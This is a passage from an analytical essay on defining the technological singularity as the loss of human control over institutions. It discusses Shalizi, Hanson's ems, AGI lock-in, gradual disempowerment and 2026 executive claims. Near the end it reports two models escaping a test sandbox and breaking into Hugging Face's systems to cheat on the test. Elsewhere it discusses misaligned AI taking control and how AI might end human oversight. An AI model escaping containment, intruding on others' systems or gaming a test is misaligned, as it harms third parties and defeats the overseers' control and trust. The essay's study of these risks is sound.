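- It survives under human control if some group of people can change what it does, or stop it.

The Roman Senate survived in name for about six centuries after Augustus became the first emperor. Senators met, debated and voted, but emperors made the most important decisions.

Allenby thinks something similar has happened to free speech in the United States. The First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict speech, has had the same wording since 1791. But he argues that it no longer protects free speech in practice, because social media companies now decide who gets a hearing through their terms of service. A lawyer could answer that the amendment was only ever meant to stop the government from silencing people, and that courts still use it for that. Whether it has largely failed depends on whether its function is to let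 citizens reach an audience or to restrain the government. Anyone who defines the singularity by the loss of function has to decide first what each institution's function is, or they will be able to find a singularity in almost any period.

The same thing happens with whole constitutions. In *Transcript of Episode 76* of The Jim Rutt Show, the host told Borders that the US Constitution was brilliant but obsolete, since it was written for some 2.5 million people before the age of fossil fuels. Borders replied that it needed to be enforced rather than replaced. Both thought American government was working badly, and the fact that the Constitution still existed in name would not have helped settle their disagreement.

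An institution is under human control if some group of people can direct it, even a small and unpleasant group, as in a dictatorship. Individuals may still have no power over it. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, describes how the scale and impersonality of markets and bureaucracies make them opaque, so that individuals caught up in them are often powerless. A taxpayer, for example, can't change a single line of the tax code, but the legislature could rewrite it next month.

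Having control is also different from being needed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the singularity as a state where human input is no longer needed to sustain the global economy and civilization. Humans could still have control in that state, just as a landowner whose manager does all the work can still sell the estate. Being needed doesn't guarantee control either, since a slave chained to an oar is needed to row the ship but controls nothing. People who are no longer needed may well lose control later, but the two events could be decades apart.

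### Has the singularity already happened?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi posed the hardest test for the institutional definition. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he argued it well, going through the features that people expect of the singularity and finding each one in that period.

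- Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict where it would lead.
- Human life changed profoundly, including its ecology, its ways of thinking and its social organization.
- Old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced a fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast and inhuman systems for processing information and exercising control came into being, namely markets and modern bureaucracies.
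- Those systems kept expanding and drew in more and more of the world.

The second and fifth items directly concern institutions. Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies treat people "like straw dogs", including the people whose minds and bodies make them up. He avoided attributing purposes to these institutions because they are not intelligent in the way we are.

The political theorist David Runciman (2023) reached a similar conclusion from the history of the state. In *The Handover*, he calls modern states and corporations artificial agents with superhuman powers. People began building them in the seventeenth century, and they transformed human life so thoroughly that he calls the result the "First Singularity". He argues that they differ from ancient Rome or the medieval Church because people can reproduce the same model almost anywhere, as they have in Denmark and South Korea. If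 he is right, an earlier singularity produced the state and economy that the next one would sweep away in Shanahan's account.

A short reply to Shalizi in The New Atlantis argued that if a singularity can happen without our noticing, or if people can debate whether it happened, it cannot be the one its worshippers hope for. This is surely right about their hopes, but it is a weaker objection to the definition, because people often recognize a turning point only later, and nobody at the time had heard of a singularity to look for.

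The case of the American historian Henry Adams further supports the reply. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had lived through seven decades of what Shalizi calls the singularity and had studied its acceleration more closely than almost anyone, but he thought the climax was still to come.

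### Scoring the Industrial Revolution

Whether Shalizi is right under the institutional definition depends on what counts as losing an institution. The table below compares Britain in 1750 with Britain at the end of 1918.

| Institution | Name | Main function | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Kept | Kept: defence, taxes and public order, with schools and pensions added | Kept, with many more voters |
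| Law | Kept | Kept: settling disputes and punishing crime | Kept: Parliament could rewrite it |
| Markets | Kept | Kept: bringing buyers and sellers together | Disputed |
| Paid work | Kept | Kept: income in return for labour | Kept, but factory owners gained power over workers |
| Family | Kept | Partly kept: raising children, but making far fewer goods at home | Kept |

Control of the state spread to more people. Fewer than one adult in ten could vote in 1750, compared with about three in four at the election of December 1918. The family lost much of its function. In 1750 many households spun, wove or farmed together, and by 1918 most people worked for someone outside the family and sent their children to school.

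Markets are the difficult case. In 1750, magistrates in many towns fixed the price of bread under a medieval law. By 1836 Parliament had abolished the practice everywhere, and the price then depended on millions of decisions that nobody coordinated. This is the kind of change Shalizi has in mind. But by the end of 1918, because of the war, the British government was fixing food prices again and rationing sugar, meat and butter. Parliament had kept the power to overrule the market during the eighty years in between, though it mostly chose not to use it.

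The number of institutions lost, and the verdict, vary with the standard. The threshold here is three out of five.

| An institution is lost if | Institutions lost | Was it a singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| its name and outward forms disappear | none | No |
| it stops doing its main job | none, or one if the family's main job was production | No |
| no group of people can direct it | none, or one if we accept Shalizi's view of markets | No |
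| it comes to work impersonally, on a vast scale | three: the state, markets and paid work | Yes |
| it no longer has the form it had in 1750 | all five | Yes |

Shanahan's phrase "in their present form" matches the last row. Taken literally, his definition makes the Industrial Revolution a singularity, as Shalizi claims. A defender can accept this result, as Hanson does for his own definition, or require that institutions lose more than their present form.

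Requiring institutions to disappear in name would be a mistake. If machines ran every government and kept human kings to sign documents, states would survive only in name. Requiring institutions to stop functioning is better, but it leads to arguments like the one about the First Amendment, and it misses the case where an institution functions perfectly but serves somebody else's purposes.

Human control is the most promising standard, and by that standard the Industrial Revolution wasn't a singularity, because it moved control from one group of people to another. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that industrialists started with much less capital than the landowners but rapidly overtook them in effective wealth. The landowners lost their dominance even though they kept legal title to their land.

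Runciman grants that states and corporations have not yet escaped entirely from their human origins and make-up. They consist of people, who can refuse to obey. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had orders to fire on crowds joined the crowds instead, and the Tsar abdicated within a week. Russia's army and bureaucracy were as vast and impersonal as any that Shalizi describes, but they stopped working when enough of their members stopped following orders.

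Britain is a favourable case. The same table for Hawaii or much of Africa would show that local people lost control of their states and courts, and sometimes lost the institutions altogether. But other people took control of whatever replaced them, so these were losses for particular peoples, not for humanity as a whole.

### The adoption of farming

In the Knight Institute's *AI as social technology*, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell contrast modern societies with hunter-gatherer communities, where everyone knows everyone well. People who deal with millions of strangers need markets, bureaucracies and other impersonal arrangements, and Shalizi and Farrell write that these have "devoured older and more intimate forms of social organization". Farming began that process, because villages and later cities brought together more people than a band of foragers.

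Of the five institutions on the list, foragers 12,000 years ago had only the family and perhaps some trade. They had no state, written law or wages to lose, so the list makes farming look almost harmless, even though farming may have changed social life more than factories did. The list suits the present but can't be used to compare it with other periods.

A better approach would be to list the jobs that institutions do. People in any society have to keep order, settle disputes, distribute goods, organize work and raise children. Among foragers, the band did most of this. After people adopted farming, village headmen, landowners, priests and kings gradually took over most of these jobs. If a singularity happens when existing institutions lose their main functions, the adoption of farming was one, but the Industrial Revolution was not. If it requires that people lose control, neither was,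 because people remained in control both times.

*The Singularity Has Come and Gone* (2020) places the singularity even earlier, at the beginning of social organization, which its abstract describes as seemingly inseparable from the beginning of the human species. That event can't have ended any human institutions, since there were none before it.

### Does the loss have to be sudden?

Farming took thousands of years to replace foraging, so a definition can exclude it by setting a time limit, such as the decade in Transpolitica's. *A World of Views* (2014) rejects any limit and redefines the singularity as a continuous expansion of intelligence since the beginning of civilization, during which conservative structures will "either disintegrate or adapt". A singularity defined this way has no recognizable boundary and gives people no reason to act differently now.

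In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell drops Shalizi's end date of 1918 and describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still unfolding, with electrification, computers and AI as successive stages. It is slow because new technology often requires profound social and economic changes, and people fight politically over which changes to make and who should benefit. If this is right, institutions largely determine how fast technology spreads, so they are unlikely to disappear in the blink of an eye, as Vinge thought the old rules might.

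A time limit would also exclude cases that ought to count as a singularity. Suppose people gradually lost control of every government and economy between 2030 and 2180, with each generation having slightly less influence than the one before, until the last had none. That last generation would be no better off than if the loss had been sudden.

Without a time limit, a definition based on changes in form would make every long stretch of history a singularity, as the example with 1% a year showed. A definition based on human control avoids this problem because ten thousand years of ordinary change, including farming, conquest and industry, have never removed people from control of their institutions. This definition can therefore allow a slow singularity.

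### War, plague and choice

A nuclear war or a plague could destroy most institutions in a few months. Adding "caused by technology" to the definition excludes a natural plague, but not a nuclear war or a virus made in a laboratory. In his 1983 *Omni* article, Vinge listed nuclear war and pestilence as physical catastrophes that might explain why the universe seems so empty of other intelligence, but he added that nothing makes a species' future as unknowable as technical progress.

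The definition works better if it requires technology to *take over* the work of institutions. A nuclear war might leave half a continent with no courts and no one to bring food to the cities. After a singularity in this sense, technology would still settle disputes and move food, but people would not be directing it. A machine takeover that killed everyone would also count if the machines kept an economy running, whereas human extinction from a virus would not.

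This requirement excludes nuclear war, which von Neumann may well have meant to include, since his own fears included war between states too small for their weapons. The exclusion is still worth making because the two dangers call for different preparations. Governments prepare for nuclear war with arms treaties, shelters and food stores. They would prepare for the other danger by deciding which powers never to hand over.

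People might also end institutions on purpose. Transpolitica quotes the science fiction writer David Brin, who hopes for a "positive singularity" in which people could choose dramatic self-improvement but no one would be forced to. Borders hopes that people will leave hierarchies that serve them badly. If voters abolished paid work because machines made it unnecessary, and could bring it back at the next election, one of the oldest institutions would have ended but people would still be in control, so by the control standard this would not be a singularity. Optimists may object that this definition leaves out the future they hope for. They have a point, since Brin and Kurzweil have as much right to the word as anyone. But a change that voters can reverse requires much less caution beforehand than one they can't, and a definition that treats the two alike would hide that difference.

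People can choose a change and still lose control of it. A country could hold a free and well-informed vote to give an AI system permanent authority over its courts, police and budget, with no legal or practical way to take that authority back. Its institutions would then be out of human control, even though people had chosen this. So the definition should depend on whether people can reverse the loss, not on whether they agreed to it.

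### A defensible wording

These repairs lead to the following definition.

*The technological singularity is the point after which technology has taken over most of the work of the institutions that organize human life, and people can no longer direct that work or take it back.*

This work consists of keeping order, settling disputes, distributing goods, organizing work and raising children. "Most" means at least three of these, for most of the world's people. "People" means any group of people, however small.

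Unlike "as we know them", this version also doesn't depend on when the observer lives. Bands of foragers, medieval kingdoms and modern welfare states have very little in common, but people have run all of them. If people stopped running their societies, human affairs would no longer be as anyone has known them, whether in 1750 or 2015. The idea is also at least as old as Ulam's sentence. Transpolitica quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage "have to expect the machines to take control".

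Whether people could take back an institution is a good boundary in principle, because the answer doesn't depend on whether an expert or a layman is asking. It is difficult to apply in practice, because it depends on what would happen if people tried, and they may not try. Suppose an AI system drafts a country's budget every year, and parliament approves it every year because the drafts are excellent. The records would look the same whether parliament was in full control or the treasury's software could no longer run on any other budget.

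The definition therefore gives up part of an advantage that Shanahan's had. Changes in an institution's form are common, and anyone can see them. A loss of human control would be new, but it could go unnoticed for years. Testing can reduce this problem. Hospitals regularly switch to their backup generators to check that they work before a power cut. A parliament could likewise occasionally reject the machine's budget, write its own, and see whether the treasury carries it out.

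## 2016 onwards: could human institutions outlast superhuman AI, or fail without it?

The singularity can be defined by the arrival of superhuman AI or by the end of human control of institutions. The choice matters only if one can happen without the other, because otherwise both definitions pick out the same event. Since 2016, several writers have worked out in detail how the two might occur separately.

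### Copied minds in a market economy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world run by brain emulations, or "ems". Each em is a model of a scanned human brain, with the same connections, run on a fast computer. It has the original person's habits and skills, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it a million times. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy ems, change their speed and make small tweaks, but can't usefully redesign them because brains are too complex. A typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so it would live through almost three years in one of our days.

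Copying would quickly make labour cheap, because making another copy is profitable as long as a worker earns more than the copy costs to run. Hanson expects that once ems of about a thousand different people were competing for jobs, nearly all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. Biological humans could not compete at that price and would all have to retire.

The ems would still have firms, courts, property and finance, because they would still be human minds that compete, make promises and sometimes break them. Hanson therefore thinks standard economics can predict a good deal about their world. Some institutions would change. All the copies of one person would form a "clan", and clans would raise money, bear legal liability and negotiate wages as a unit. Giving every em one vote would work badly, since a party could win an election by copying its supporters.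 Hanson considers weighting each em's vote by how fast it runs instead. If that rule also covered humans, eight million typical ems would have as many votes as all eight billion humans.

Retired humans would own land, shares and patents in an economy that doubled every few weeks, so they would become much richer even as their share of the world's wealth fell. Hanson suggests that ems might leave this property alone for the same two main reasons that we don't rob pensioners today. Robbing them would endanger the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and we have social ties to them. Ems would not expect to become human, but they would also retire, to slower speeds, and then be vulnerable in similar ways.

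This argument is reasonable for ems but weaker for other kinds of AI. European settlers in North America protected one another's property while taking land from the existing inhabitants, and the settlers' own legal system survived. An AI system that never retires would have even less reason to worry about the precedent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat it as an open question which institutions markets would need to work well once AI agents trade in them.

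The economist Bryan Caplan disputed Hanson's account of the ems in a post for Econlib (2016). He argued that most people would not see ems as human, so legal systems would not treat them as human either, and that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the copies' circumstances. He concluded that a large majority of ems would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality. Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but thinks it would bring owners little profit, because ems' wages would already be close to the cost of running them.

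Their dispute affects who would be in control. If ems own themselves and fill the courts and parliaments, institutions survive but biological humans no longer run them. If ems are slaves, humans still run them, at least at first. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan complained that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are just as human as you or me, and that otherwise about half the book would have been about biological humans. The institutional definition also has to specify whether an em is a person, because it makes the singularity depend on whether people can still direct their institutions.

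How durable an institution seems also depends on whose time we use. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that the em era might last only a year or two, and that he didn't know what would follow. A typical em would experience two years as 2,000, so it could consider property law extraordinarily durable when a human pensioner had relied on it for only two years.

Hanson's forecast now looks unlikely. He assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities. By 2026 those other kinds were far ahead, and nobody had emulated a human brain. But the book shows in detail how minds much faster than ours could transform the economy without abolishing markets or law.

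### Institutions that nobody could change

AI might also make institutions last far longer than any have so far. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first wrote in 2022, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper mostly leaves open whether anyone would want to build such institutions.

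Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution records its drafters' intentions only roughly, and judges two centuries later have to guess what the drafters would have thought about the internet. With AGI, people could store a whole mind that understood the intentions and consult it about new cases. The institution could also protect its digital records from decay by comparing copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies fails about once in 3,400 times, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. The institution would also keep copies on several continents, because a fire could destroy every copy in one building.

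The institution would then need staff who stayed loyal. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they age, die and are replaced by people with different views. AGI systems would not have to die, but they would have to keep learning about a changing world, and what they learned might alter their goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest consulting an untouched original copy of the system about important decisions, giving the facts to several copies in different orders, and comparing their answers. The institution could also reset its working systems often. If it were extremely cautious, it could forbid some kinds of philosophy or halt technological progress.

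Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and have armed it, it could watch anyone who might threaten it. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to that of a human brain. At that price, one AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost some $700 trillion a year, about six times the world's output. But the price of computation has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the bill would be under $20 trillion a year after two decades, and AGI might have made the world much richer by then.

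Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the claim about loyal staff is the least certain, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its builders intend. They point out that a dominant institution would find this problem easier, because it could manage with human-level AI and could use slow, expensive methods without worrying about competitors. If nobody solves the problem, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, which would also take control away from people.

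Finnveden and his co-authors think conflict between powerful groups is a larger obstacle to a lasting regime than the cost of building the machines. But a regime could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for centuries.

The short lives of past dictatorships are weak evidence about how long a regime with loyal AGI soldiers would last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and ended because Germany lost a war, a danger that a world government would not face. The paper also mentions Anders Sandberg's estimate that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If that is right, rivals and rebellions must end most dictatorships before old age does, and loyal AGI soldiers would remove much of that danger too.

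Lock-in also bears on the unpredictability definition. The paper defines a feature of the future as locked in when there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards, even for an extremely well-informed observer. So a lock-in makes the long-term future more predictable, as Bostrom's very stable political system would. The three reject the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, on which key aspects of civilization become almost impossible to change, because it depends on who might try to change them. A definition of the singularity based on human control has the same drawback, but can't avoid it, because it is about what people can change.

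A very durable institution can leave people in control. If an AGI police force obeyed every elected government and stopped every coup, democracy could last for a very long time with voters in charge. But if it enforced its founders' religion forever, nobody alive would be in charge, even if a parliament still met. The founders' stored minds might decide difficult cases, but the institution could reset them after each decision, so even they could not change its course.

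### Institutions that keep little but their names

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their institutions without a sudden leap in AI and without any AI system trying to seize power. This could happen even if every system did what its owner asked.

Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, boycott and strike. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to do the work. This need is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

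In the United States, about 60% of output goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms produce coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because firms need their labour. If AI does the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human workers may lose customers to a firm that replaces its workers. As people lose their wages, they lose influence over what firms produce.

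People might still become richer as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose human spending starts at 70% of the total, and automated firms' spending on their own projects makes up the rest. If human spending grows by 3% a year and the firms' spending by 10%, after fifty years people spend more than four times as much as before, but only 8% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

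Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits those systems. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both kinds of text became training data for later models. Even models from other companies could adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it persisted partly because models could easily reproduce it.

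Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helps explain why states provided schools and extended political rights. They cite "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it stayed a democracy after finding a large oil field in 1969, but it was already one by then and still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries. A state that taxed automated firms and used AI to police the streets would need its citizens much less. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws meant.

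Using one institution to repair another could move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers for their food, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The institution that needs repair can also influence the others, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. And a country that refused to hand work over to AI might fall behind those that handed it over.

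Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss by, for example, the share of output that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These measures could show which way a society was moving, but not when the loss had become irreversible. The paper lists where such thresholds lie as a question for research.

### A rupture caused by expectation

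Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that hardly anyone fights back in these gradual scenarios. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people have often organized against new machines. His examples include the Luddites, textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers.

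This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and think AI surveillance and policing could stop it before it became dangerous. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will lose their jobs before governments automate the police. If they do, protesters will face human officers, who can refuse orders as the soldiers in Petrograd did in 1917. If not, the protests may come too late.

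Jedlička's history is also better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He expects China, the United States and the European Union to follow different paths, which would make it harder for a revolt in one of them to stop AI everywhere.

Jedlička's most original idea is that the expectation of a singularity could cause a rupture. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Belief in an approaching singularity could also change events, but it might prevent what people expected. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which this expectation becomes powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which requires more than ordinary protests or regulatory delays.

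Suppose that in 2030 most people believe superintelligence is two years away. Students leave university, savers spend their pensions and a general strike brings down several governments. The new governments close the largest data centres, and nobody ever builds a superintelligence. This would be a social singularity without a technological one. Jedlička also allows for the opposite, in which people ignore the warnings and the technology arrives anyway.

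If the institutional definition requires institutions to fall out of human control, this example would not be a singularity. No machine has taken over the institutions' work, and people have used their governments to prevent this. The strikes and revolutions might still destroy many institutions in their present form, but the cause would be people's beliefs, possibly mistaken, about a technology that didn't exist.

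The concept's main weakness is that Jedlička gives no measure of "powerful enough". Without one, it is unclear whether a treaty that slowed AI by five years would be a social singularity or just very successful regulation.

Borders had already used the phrase for the shift from hierarchies to networks. Bates explains that Borders expects this shift to displace centralized education, financial intermediaries and even national governments. One tool for this is the smart contract, a program that automatically carries out an agreement recorded on a shared ledger. People could switch providers of health insurance or education without moving house, taking with them money that they once paid in tax. Borders welcomes this change, which people would cause by using a technology, whereas Jedlička describes a crisis that could begin before the technology exists.

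People would control Borders's networks only if they could overrule the programs. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in a smart contract called The DAO and took about $50 million in ether, a digital currency. Most ether users then switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money. Getting millions of people to agree on such a change might be much harder if the ledger also held their pensions.

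### Where the definitions disagree

The table below applies the rival definitions to these cases. "Optional" means the case could occur either way. The last two columns distinguish the literal institutional definition, under which institutions lose their present form, from the version under which people permanently lose control of them.

| Case | Unpredictability | Pace | Returns | Superintelligence | Institutions lose their form | People lose control |
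|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ems run the economy | No, if Hanson can forecast it | Yes | Optional | In speed only | Yes | Only if ems are not people |
| AGI enforces fixed values forever | No | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes, once irreversible |
| Fear of AI stops its development | Perhaps for a few years | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
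| Borders's networks replace the state | Optional | No | No | No | Yes | No, if people can overrule them |

The ems' economy grows fast, but its doublings need not come any closer together, which explains the entry under returns. Most of the growth comes from producing workers quickly, and Hanson expects innovation to matter less to ems than it does to us.

Gradual disempowerment deserves the most attention because it has the fewest preconditions. Firms and states have to compete, and AI has to keep getting better and cheaper, but nobody has to emulate a brain or set up a world government. Most of the definitions might not count it as a singularity. Imagine that output grows by 4% a year, AI improves steadily, and people lose their last real influence over governments in 2150. Growth never passes a dramatic threshold, research never speeds itself up, and forecasters can predict two years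 ahead as well as they ever could. If parliaments and courts keep their outward forms, this wouldn't meet the literal institutional definition either.

Someone who defines the singularity by superhuman intelligence could reply that AI able to replace people in nearly every role is already superhuman. That is true if "superhuman" means slightly better than people and much cheaper. But Good's ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass every human at everything, and firms would replace their workers with AI long before such a machine was available.

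A permanent lock-in is less likely, since it requires both reliable control of AI and an enormous concentration of power. The unpredictability definition excludes it, and a definition that requires superintelligence could too, because human-level AI may be enough to cause a lock-in.

The ems are the least likely case, but they reveal a fault in the definition based on control. If ems count as people, then people still run everything and there has been no singularity, even though every biological human has lost the chance to earn a living. The definition based on pace gives a more sensible answer here. Counting only biological humans would fix the control definition and suit its purpose of helping people now alive to prepare, but an em who remembers being born might reasonably object to being excluded.

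People could plausibly panic about AI well before the panic was strong enough to stop the technology. Most of the definitions rightly exclude Jedlička's case, because a revolt that prevents machines from taking over is a different danger from the takeover. But a finance ministry that prepared only for a machine takeover would be unready if savers emptied the banks because they expected one. The danger from panic needs its own name, and "social singularity" would be a better one if Borders had not already used it.

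## 2025 and 2026: testing claims that the singularity has begun

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Several of his competitors have since made similar announcements, though they don't all seem to mean the same event.

### Who says it has begun

In January 2026, according to LaPresse (2026), Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as a point of no return where AI surpasses human intelligence. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reports that later that month he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. This implies that AI had not yet met his own definition when he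 said the singularity had begun.

At the end of January, Musk said Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, showed "just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, also reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wasn't sure the agents were coordinating anything but called them "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare".

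Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, closed a Google product show in May 2026 by telling the audience they were "at the foothills of the singularity". He later said that in his interpretation the term "means the era that we're in", as Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Under that definition, the claim would be true in any era.

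On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman went further than he had in his essay. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes him to mean that AI can now improve itself. But according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), he put humanity only "on the eve of the singularity" on another podcast, released on 6 December. He may have changed his mind about the date or the meaning. In December he was talking about models much smarter than people, which is closer to Vinge's definition.

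Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". This phrase is more careful than "the singularity" because an exponential curve has no special date to announce.

### Two denials

Days before the July podcast, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a security test. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for material to help them cheat on the test. Some people took this as evidence for Altman's claim. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed in an interview for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that in a singularity the AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself.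 These models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Riemer and Peter (2026) find two conditions for the singularity in Vinge's essay, self-improvement and intelligence beyond ours, and argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that current systems meet neither. A language model's internal numbers do not change after training, while people are using it, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To get a better model, people have to start another training run.

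That is accurate, but a feedback loop doesn't have to run inside a single model. Good's ultraintelligent machine designed its successor. If a model writes the code and plans the experiments for the next model, the loop includes the company that owns both, and the question is how much of the work people still do. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

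Riemer and Peter also deny that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Machines draft contracts better than nearly all people but fail at things any child can do, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a fair objection to calling today's models superhuman, but it would not apply to a machine that surpassed everyone at everything, because that machine would rank highest on every scale.

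### What a gentle singularity leaves out

Altman's essay keeps a cause of the singularity and drops the two consequences that most writers cared about.

Altman expects feedback to speed up progress greatly. AI helps researchers build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Profits pay for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots.

People can still mostly predict what is coming. Altman finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he expects living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable". Although he says we have passed the event horizon, he also predicted that systems that can work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that do useful tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction came true, which is some evidence that people past his event horizon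 can still predict the near future.

In Altman's account, institutions also survive. Whole classes of jobs disappear, but people find new ones, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Families carry on, and society probably won't adopt a new social contract "all at once", though he adds that after a few decades the gradual changes will have amounted to something big.

It is then hard to see what makes this a singularity. Altman describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That was also true in 1950, so it can't explain why the takeoff started in 2025. The comparison with an event horizon fits in that a traveller falling into a black hole notices nothing as she crosses it, but she also can't turn back. In December 2026 Altman asked governments to limit how far AI may get ahead of people, so that people stay in control of the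 future. If such limits can still work, humanity has not passed a point of no return.

Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that under Altman's version, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Altman also expects wonders to become routine, so boredom would fit his claim as well as astonishment would. This makes the claim very difficult to test.

A slow loss of control over institutions would be no less serious than a sudden one, but Altman treats the gradual pace of change as a reason not to worry. Mowshowitz objects to this in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be.

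### A date from a curve

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, an online essay from February 2026, makes a numerical prediction, unlike the executives' statements. It is partly a joke, since its author calls the project "unhinged" and gives the date to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034. But its curve-fitting method is real and worth checking, because serious forecasters also fit such curves.

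The author took five measures of AI progress and fitted to each a hyperbola,

y = k/(T − t) + c

where t is the date, T is the date of the singularity, and k and c are constants that differ between the measures. The obvious procedure is to choose the T that fits all five best, but it fails. A hyperbola whose singularity is far away is almost a straight line. If a ten-year record begins 1,000 years before T, the curve is only 2% steeper at the end than at the start, whereas if it begins 20 years before, the curve is four times as steep. Noisy data that lie roughly on a line therefore push T as far into the future as the search allows.

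So the author tested each measure separately to see whether the fit was best at some finite date T, and excluded any measure whose fit kept improving as T moved further away. Only one of the five passed: the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months. The essay concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate, while human excitement about them is growing towards infinity.

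The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because most of the other measures could hardly have passed.

| Measure | Could it show a singularity? |
|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | No, they can't exceed 100% |
| Amount of text a dollar buys | Hardly, because the author used its logarithm, which turns exponential growth into a straight line |
| Time between major releases | Perhaps, but it didn't |
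| Share of code that AI writes | No, it can't exceed 100%, and there were only two data points |
| Papers about emergence | Yes |

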